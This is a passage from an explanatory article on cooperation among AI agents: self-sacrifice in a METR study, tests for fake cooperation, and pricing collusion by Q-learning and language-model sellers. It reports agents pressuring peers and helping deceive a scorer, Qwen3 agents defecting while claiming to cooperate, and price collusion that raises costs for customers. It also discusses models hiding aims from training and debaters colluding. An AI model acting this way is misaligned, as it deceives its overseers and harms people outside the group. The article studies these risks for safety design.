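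Some of this research required what METR calls "self-risking experiments". Some agents volunteered to crash the program they were supposed to exploit, to test whether the system would replace it with an easier version the group had prepared. If it did not, the agent could not recover the original and would almost certainly fail its task. Other agents recruited volunteers, looking for agents with little budget left and sometimes pressuring them heavily. Several runs crashed or ended while giving the group useful information.

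A simple explanation for this behaviour is that the agents thought they had nothing to lose by making the sacrifice. Patience can't explain it, because an agent whose run has ended can't receive anything in return. In the donation game, an agent with even a slight concern for others will cooperate if c is close to zero. An agent with an impossible task had no score to lose. Others had already seen the answer to their task illegitimately and believed that the scorer would disqualify them. One recruiter told such an agent that there was "NO scoring value loss" in taking part. METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented this check, so some agents may have given up a score they could still have obtained.

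The agents may have had reasons to help beyond thinking they had little to lose. METR also found that they were generally inclined to help their peers. i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) reports three hypotheses from Or Rubin, a sociology researcher at Tel Aviv University. The agents may have given in to repeated requests because training makes models agreeable, they may have absorbed examples of self-sacrifice from human writing, or they may have trained on shared rewards. The Avalon-M1 experiments make the third hypothesis plausible in principle, but METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training.

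### What models write about the future and what they do

One way to gauge a language-model agent's patience is to read its explanations of its choices, which in some cases closely match its behaviour. In ALIGN's donation game at γ = 0.5, DeepSeek-V3.1 in thinking mode wrote that cooperating was worth about 2 and defecting about −0.333. Both figures are correct if an agent that defects once goes on donating but never receives anything again. The model's cooperation rate also rose from 0 per cent at γ = 0.1 to 80 per cent at γ = 0.5, as this calculation implies.

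GPT-4o mini gave a similar reason in a version of the game with γ = 0.99, writing that cooperation "maximizes my expected payoff in the long run". But it cooperated just as often at γ = 0.1, where later payoffs count for almost nothing, so its choice did not depend on the reason it gave. There is similar evidence for other chat models. Removing the step in which agents reflect on their experience raised Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's cooperation from 60 to 98 per cent, so its cooperation probably did not come from careful thought about later payoffs.

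An agent can also state a far-sighted goal and then reason short-sightedly. With reflection on, one Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite agent wrote that it aimed to maximise its long-term discounted reward, then defected because it saw no way for its action to affect later rounds. It had overlooked the message the recipient was about to post.

Agents' reports to each other can be even less reliable. In another version of the ALIGN game, donors could publish their own account of what they had done. Qwen3-235B agents defected in every round and reported this truthfully only 36 per cent of the time. One reasoned that with no history yet, no punishment was credible, so it should defect and claim to have cooperated. DeepSeek-V3.1 in thinking mode cooperated and told the truth in every round, but an agent that judged partners by their own statements would have trusted both models.

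It is therefore safer to change one fact about the future, such as γ or whether the last round is known, and see whether the agent's choices change. This test can still miss an agent that breaks its promise only when it has to make the sacrifice. In one of the two fatal Avalon-M1 runs, an agent drawn in the lottery wrote on the first day that it was "Happy to go if the group thinks I should". On the seventh day, with the air gone, it was still aboard and wrote that it was not volunteering.

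## Checking that cooperation is real and harms nobody outside

Agents that cooperate throughout training may stop when something changes. They may never have discovered that defecting earns more reward, or they may cooperate only with copies of themselves. The tests below check for these weaknesses, starting roughly with those that need the fewest resources. A group that passes every test can still cooperate at the expense of people outside it.

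### Raising the exploration rate

Defecting always gives a higher payoff in the one-shot donation game, but Geng and colleagues found that two Q-learning agents can end up cooperating most of the time. This happens if both start with the same, sufficiently optimistic estimates and the exploration rate ε is below 1 − √(c/b), which is about 0.42 for b = 3 and c = 1.

The agents underestimate what defecting earns because they have mostly tried it when their partner was defecting too, and they correct this mistake too slowly. While both cooperate, each rarely tries defecting, which would earn it 3 instead of 2, so its estimate for defection rises slowly. Both agents started out alike, so they switch to defecting at about the same time, when that estimate overtakes the one for cooperation. Each then earns 0, and because they defect in nearly every round, the estimate soon drops and both return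 to cooperating.

Under Geng and colleagues' formula, such agents cooperate in about 92 per cent of rounds when the exploration rate, ε, is 0.1 and 60 per cent when it is 0.4. At ε = 0.5 they cooperate in only 25 per cent, the rate that random moves alone would produce. A drop in the cooperation rate to half the exploration rate is therefore the sign that cooperation has failed.

Real cooperation can also break down when agents explore a lot. With the same payoffs, for example, win-stay lose-shift fails at exploration rates above about 0.23. If cooperation collapses, two further checks can distinguish real cooperation from false. The experimenter can restart training with agents that initially prefer defection, since false cooperation needs an optimistic start. Or they can freeze one agent and measure what the other would earn by defecting against it for many rounds. A false cooperator will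 have been earning 2 when it could have earned 3.

### Unfamiliar partners

Agents that have trained together may rely on habits that strangers don't share. Melting Pot is a public suite of games for testing this. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced it with about 85 test scenarios. Researchers train a population of agents in one of the games by any method. In the test, some of these agents play the same game with others they have never met. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains that the game stays familiar so that the test isolates how well agents cope with new social situations.

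One sign of failure is that the agents earn a far lower return with strangers than they earned with each other. It helps to vary the proportion of trained agents to strangers, because placing one trained agent among strangers shows whether they can exploit it, while placing one stranger among trained agents shows whether the group will cooperate with a newcomer. A fixed set of strangers becomes less useful as developers tune their agents to it, and the 2021 paper suggests adding newer agents to the test populations over time.

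Agents can do well in Melting Pot's games without passing its test scenarios. *CoDreamer* (2024), for instance, used four of the games without the test scenarios and gave every agent the sum of all rewards, so its results measure teamwork among familiar partners with no conflict of interest.

### Defectors and exploiters

The next test is to make one agent defect for a single round and then let it follow its own policy again. If the others don't react, they can be exploited. If they never cooperate again, they are playing something like grim trigger, and one accident in deployment could end cooperation permanently. The best response is to punish the defector just long enough to make the defection unprofitable, then return to cooperation.

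A forced defection tests only one way of cheating. To look for others, an experimenter can freeze the trained agents and train a new one to earn as much as possible against them, as DUOS's designers did. The important results are how much more the new agent earns than it would by cooperating, and how much the trained agents lose. The table shows the long-run averages against an agent that always defects, with b = 3 and c = 1. Mutual cooperation would give both agents 2.

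| Frozen agent | Defector earns | Frozen agent earns |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3 | −1 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Grim trigger | 0 | 0 |

Only the unconditional cooperator is worth exploiting. But the win-stay lose-shift agent loses half a point per round to a partner that defects out of malice or incompetence, because it cooperates again every second round.

Researchers often summarise exploitability as NashConv, the total that all agents could gain if each switched to its best reply while the others stayed the same. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) reports NashConv for 28 simulated markets, each with two pricing algorithms. It exceeded 5 per cent of one firm's monopoly profit in only three of them. The largest value came from a market where two copies of UCB, an algorithm that favours options it has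 tried little, kept prices near the ceiling.

A high value can be misleading if the calculation covers only one round, since it will also be high for agents that cooperate because they expect punishment. The exploiter therefore has to play the whole repeated game, so that it faces the response to its defection.

### Removing the future, and counting each agent's return

If agents cooperate to earn later rewards, they should stop when those rewards disappear. An experimenter can retrain them with γ below the threshold for their game, or tell language-model agents which round is the last. Most of the reasoning models in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* passed this test because they stopped donating.

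An agent that keeps cooperating has some other reason. It may value its partner's reward, which could be welcome. Or it may not have discovered that defecting would earn it more reward, in which case further training could end the cooperation. The exploration test helps distinguish these cases.

For every result, researchers should report each agent's return alongside the group's total, and compare it with what that agent would have earned if nobody had cooperated. If cooperation raises the total from 10 to 14 but lowers one agent's return from 2 to 0, that agent's owner would do better to withdraw. Requiring an equal share of the total is a stricter standard, and a result can meet one standard but not the other.

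### When cooperation is collusion

None of these tests measures whether the cooperation harms anyone outside the group. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulates a market in which four sellers set prices for similar products that cost 1 to make. Each seller earns 0.08 per period if all four charge the competitive price of 1.33, and 0.20 if they all charge the monopoly price of 2.05. A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34, and each rival's profit drops to 0.08.

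To the sellers, keeping the price high is cooperation and undercutting is defection. Applying the grim-trigger formula to these profits gives

γ ≥ (0.34 − 0.20)/(0.34 − 0.08) ≈ 0.54

so sellers more patient than this can deter that price cut with the threat of a permanent price war. They need no agreement and no messages, only a record of past prices. Economists call this tacit collusion.

Customers pay 54 per cent more than under competition, and the share of demand that goes unmet rises from 2 to 24 per cent. The sellers might still pass every test above, because they punish defectors, resist exploiters and each earn more than they would by competing. Whatever helps agents preserve a shared field, such as patience, memory and a clear view of one another's actions, also helps sellers keep prices high.

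### Q-learning sellers

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simple learning algorithms would learn to collude without being instructed to. Two Q-learning sellers each chose among 15 prices, remembered only the last period's prices and had a discount factor of γ = 0.95. They tried prices at random at first, then did so less and less. A session ended when neither seller's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods, and each experiment consisted of 1,000 sessions.

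The researchers measured collusion by the profit gain, which is 0 per cent at competitive profits and 100 per cent at monopoly profits. It averaged between 70 and 90 per cent across a wide range of learning rates and exploration schedules. In the setting they studied most closely, it was 85 per cent with two sellers, 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four.

High prices alone would not prove collusion, since the sellers might have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one seller to cut its price for one period. The rival responded by dropping its own price from 1.78 to about 1.54, and in most cases the punishment ended after five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the cheater's discounted profit by 3 to 4 per cent on average and was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. The sellers never learned grim trigger, probably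 because random exploration would have left them stuck in a price war.

They also calculated each seller's best reply to its rival's final strategy, including its punishments. In about half the sessions, both sellers were playing best replies along the path they followed. On average, sellers gave up 0.2 per cent of their possible payoff, whereas Geng and colleagues' false cooperators would lose a third.

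As expected, the profit gain fell smoothly as the discount factor γ was lowered. It reached 16 per cent at γ = 0.35, slightly below this market's grim-trigger threshold of about 0.4. Up to 12 of those 16 percentage points could come from the sellers having to choose from a fixed list of prices. Below 0.35, the gain rose slightly. Calvano and colleagues suspect this is because a lower γ gives new experience more weight in the updates, which interferes with learning. Sellers without memory also gained little.

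An earlier study by Waltman and Kaymak shows why this check matters. Calvano and colleagues recount that its Q-learning firms restricted output, which raised prices, but restricted it even more when they had no memory and ignored the future. Such firms cannot sustain punishments, so at least some of the apparent collusion was probably a failure to learn.

Researchers still dispute how far the result extends beyond Q-learning. Lee cites several studies in which high prices came from too little exploration or from the learning rule itself, and one in which the outcome depended on whether the algorithm learned what its other prices would have earned. Bichler and colleagues tried seven other learning algorithms in a market where the cheapest seller wins every customer. After ten million periods, 20 of the 21 pairings without UCB had reached competitive prices. They did not include Q-learning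 in that comparison, and undercutting is much more profitable in their market, so the results are compatible, but they suggest that collusion is far from automatic.

Another objection is that the sellers learn slowly. In the middle of the range of settings that Calvano and colleagues tried, sellers needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which is over 2,000 years at one price change a day. But they start raising prices much earlier, and a firm could train its algorithm in a simulator first.

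### German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence from a real market, German petrol stations, after pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stations do not announce that they have adopted the software, so the team had to infer it. Clark and Ershov (2023), who both worked on the study, explain the method in an article of the same title. The team looked for sudden changes in four habits, including how often a station changed its prices and how quickly it responded to rivals. They classed a station as an adopter if at least two of these changes occurred within four weeks. About a fifth of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017.

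Stations that adopt may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as a source of variation in each station's own decision. By this method, adoption raised margins by about 15 per cent. The effect appeared only at stations with local competitors, so better forecasting of demand is unlikely to be the main explanation. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and then by almost 40 per cent compared with areas where none did. (An earlier working paper by Assad and colleagues gave 28 per cent for areas with two stations.)

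After every station in an area had adopted pricing software, each became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Quick matching makes undercutting less attractive because the benefit lasts only until the rival responds, and so has the same effect as raising γ. Suppose a firm values profit a month from now at half its value today. If rivals take a month to respond, its γ per round is 0.5, but if they respond within a day, γ is about 0.98. Faster software can therefore make collusion possible between firms that are no more patient than before.

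The study cannot show what the software learned, or whether stations in the same area used the same product. A shared supplier might coordinate its customers' prices directly, which is a different problem from independent algorithms learning to punish each other. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence that any of the companies broke the law.

### Language-model sellers

Language models can set prices above the competitive level without long training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for 300 periods in a market like Calvano and colleagues', where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.92. They instructed the models to maximize long-run profit and did not mention collusion. Prices ended above the competitive level whether or not the prompt included a statement that lower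 prices increase sales, though they were lower when it did. When the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was 1.79.

They also tested whether the agents' stated fear of price wars affected their choices. They rewound runs to an early period, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again. The agent then set a substantially higher price. This is stronger evidence than the notes alone, because the experiment changed only the reasoning.

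*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied patience directly by stating a discount factor in the prompt. The sellers used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 periods. The competitive price falls as more sellers join, so the last column compares each average with the competitive price for that number of sellers.

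| Sellers | Average price | Above competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two with γ = 0 | 1.47 | 0% |
| One with γ = 0.95, one with γ = 0 | 1.62 | 10% |
| Two with γ = 0.95 | 1.80 | 22% |
| Three patient sellers | 2.00 | 46% |
| Four patient sellers | 1.63 | 23% |
| Five patient sellers | 1.51 | 15% |

Keppo and colleagues compare every group with the two-seller competitive price of 1.47, which puts prices in the three larger groups 36, 11 and 3 per cent above that benchmark. They conclude that five sellers fail to collude. That conclusion looks too strong when the benchmark is the competitive price for five sellers, about 1.31, although these sellers never settled on a stable price. Three sellers reached the full monopoly price for their market, but collusion weakened with more than three. It also weakened when one of two sellers could not see the other's past prices. Prices in that case were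 only 7 per cent above the competitive level.

Fish and colleagues found no such effect of patience. When they told their agents that "profit received sooner is always preferred to profit received later", the average price was 1.685, compared with 1.689 without this instruction, and the agents wrote about price wars more often. The two results need not conflict, because Keppo and colleagues set γ to exactly 0. Fish and colleagues' prompt still asked for profit over many periods and didn't specify γ, and even an agent with γ = 0.99 prefers earlier profit. Telling agents to prefer earlier profit evidently doesn't have the same effect as making them ignore future profit.

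Most of these experiments used copies of one model. Lee instead placed inexpensive models from four companies in the four-seller market, with reasoning at its lowest setting, and ran each combination 20 times, with 200 periods per run. When all four sellers used the same model, Claude sellers captured 79 per cent of the extra profit from monopoly, Gemini sellers 72 per cent, DeepSeek sellers 24 per cent and GPT sellers none.

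However, the GPT sellers were not competing. Their prices gradually rose above the monopoly level, where so many customers stopped buying that the sellers lost profit too. A regulator who looked only at profits would have missed the harm to customers, so a test for harm to outsiders has to measure outcomes for them.

In mixed markets, Gemini opened with the highest price and kept the market price up, but it earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which priced a few cents lower, with DeepSeek earning the most. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut only about one time in five. The market's total profit would not show that the seller doing the most to sustain the cooperation benefited the least of the three.

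How a company deploys a model can matter as much as which model it chooses. Bichler and colleagues found that sellers kept prices high when they saw the full history of rivals' prices and chose one price each period. Sellers that instead updated a range of prices every 25 periods, using a summary of past results, moved towards competitive prices when they played each other. Checking only the prompt and the model would therefore not be enough.

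The law has difficulty with all of this because it mostly targets explicit agreements. Clark and Ershov note that in most jurisdictions, a firm that adopts pricing software on its own breaks no competition law. They discuss the option of having authorities test algorithms in simulated markets and flag those that punish price cuts to keep prices high. This is the forced-defection test again, except that here the authorities want agents that don't punish the defection.

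### Making agents short-sighted on purpose

Keppo and colleagues' sellers with γ = 0 did not collude, which suggests that making models myopic could be a more general safety measure. The online essay *Non-myopia stories* uses the word *myopic* for a model that gives no weight to anything after the current training episode. Such a model can still have a high γ and plan carefully within an episode.

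One of the two main reasons developers want a model to be indifferent to later episodes is that a model that cares about them has a reason to influence how training changes it. It might hide aims that its developers would correct, or avoid trying a behaviour so that training never reinforces it. An indifferent model gains nothing by doing either.

The second reason is that AI systems meant to check each other may collude. In AI safety via debate, two systems argue opposite sides of a question and try to expose each other's errors to a judge. If the same systems debate repeatedly, they face an iterated prisoner's dilemma in which both could benefit by going easy on each other. The developers want both systems to defect by exposing each other's errors, and short-sighted debaters have less reason to do otherwise.

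Several methods for making agents cooperate, including M-FOS and COALA-PG, are designed to reward an agent for influencing what others learn over many episodes. A developer who uses them gives up some of the protection that indifference to later episodes would provide.

The obvious drawback is that the agent loses useful planning. An agent that ignores next season will strip the field, and one that maintains software only to pass today's tests may leave problems for later. Making episodes only long enough to cover the task partly addresses this. It works for a repair that takes an afternoon, but gives little protection when the task is to run a company for ten years. In the discussion below the essay, one commenter argues that a system able to plan ahead will outperform one that only repeats what worked before, so competition will favour planning. Another doubts this holds in complex environments,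 where errors in the system's predictions could make its plans worse. Even if the first commenter is right, an agent can plan within an episode and still be indifferent to what happens afterward.

### How long-term aims may arise anyway

Training in short episodes also may not produce a short-sighted model. *Non-myopia stories* gives six ways a stamp-collecting AI that receives its reward at the end of each day might come to care about later days.

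A language model may pick up long-term goals during training by imitating people or fictional characters who have them. Training may also favour simple goals, and "collect stamps" is simpler than "collect stamps until 11:59 pm today".

The training signal can also favor long-term planning in two ways. First, suppose developers train 100 copies of a model, updating each on its recent reward, and every 50 days replace the worst 50 with copies of the best 50. This replacement favors anything that helped a copy over the whole period, including sacrifices on one day that paid off on another. Keeping the best of several versions of a model has a similar but weaker effect. Second, the reward can depend on forecasts. If a programmer scores a new feature by how many users they expect it to bring, the model can learn to plan for user growth that happens long after the episode ends.

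The fifth way is trade. Someone might offer stamps today in return for a favour tomorrow, or each day's collector might help the next day's collector because it expects that similar collectors before it did the same. Training would tend to remove such help if it lowered that day's reward.

The most worrying possibility is that training favours long-term aims because they make a model behave better in the short term. Suppose a model wants only blue stamps, but its training rewards collecting stamps of any colour. If the model cares only about today, it collects blue ones and scores badly, whereas if it cares about the future, it may collect every colour for now so that training doesn't change its preference.

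Most of these are arguments rather than observations, but the essay cites experiments by Krueger and colleagues in which adding an outer selection step sometimes made models act for the sake of later episodes. An ordinary Q-learner also did this. These results are enough to show that developers need to test for short-sightedness and cannot infer it from episode length.

Short-sighted agents can also collude when collusion doesn't depend on later rewards. A binding contract or a mediator can make cooperation increase an agent's immediate reward, which is enough at γ = 0, and some of the agents that METR investigated helped others deceive a scorer with no prospect of getting anything in return. Designers who limit how much agents value what happens after an episode therefore still need to limit what the agents can say to each other and monitor what they do.

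### Whose future and whose good should count

Before encouraging agents to cooperate, a designer can work through these questions:

- **Who is affected but has no agent in the game?** List customers, neighbours and later users, and measure their outcomes directly. The agents' rewards may not reveal the harm.
- **Would those people prefer the agents to compete?** If so, as with sellers, bidders, debaters and systems that monitor each other, don't train the agents on a shared reward or for reciprocity. Consider restricting their messages and their view of one another's past actions.
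- **When does the damage from a bad choice appear?** The agents' horizon should reach at least that far. For a shared field this may mean several seasons.
- **Does the task require anything beyond that?** If not, end the episode there, and check that neither the scoring nor the selection of models rewards effects that come later.
- **Could an agent gain by changing its own training, its successors or its overseers?** Its reward should not depend on these, however patient it needs to be in other respects.
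- **Whose reward does each agent count?** An agent that works for one user can reasonably put that user first, but a group reward may make it sacrifice that user for the others. The user should know which applies.
- **Does every member do at least as well as it would without cooperation?** If not, compensate those who lose or let them leave.
- **Who can end the arrangement?** Someone outside the group should be able to see what the agents are doing and stop it, including when all the agents are satisfied.
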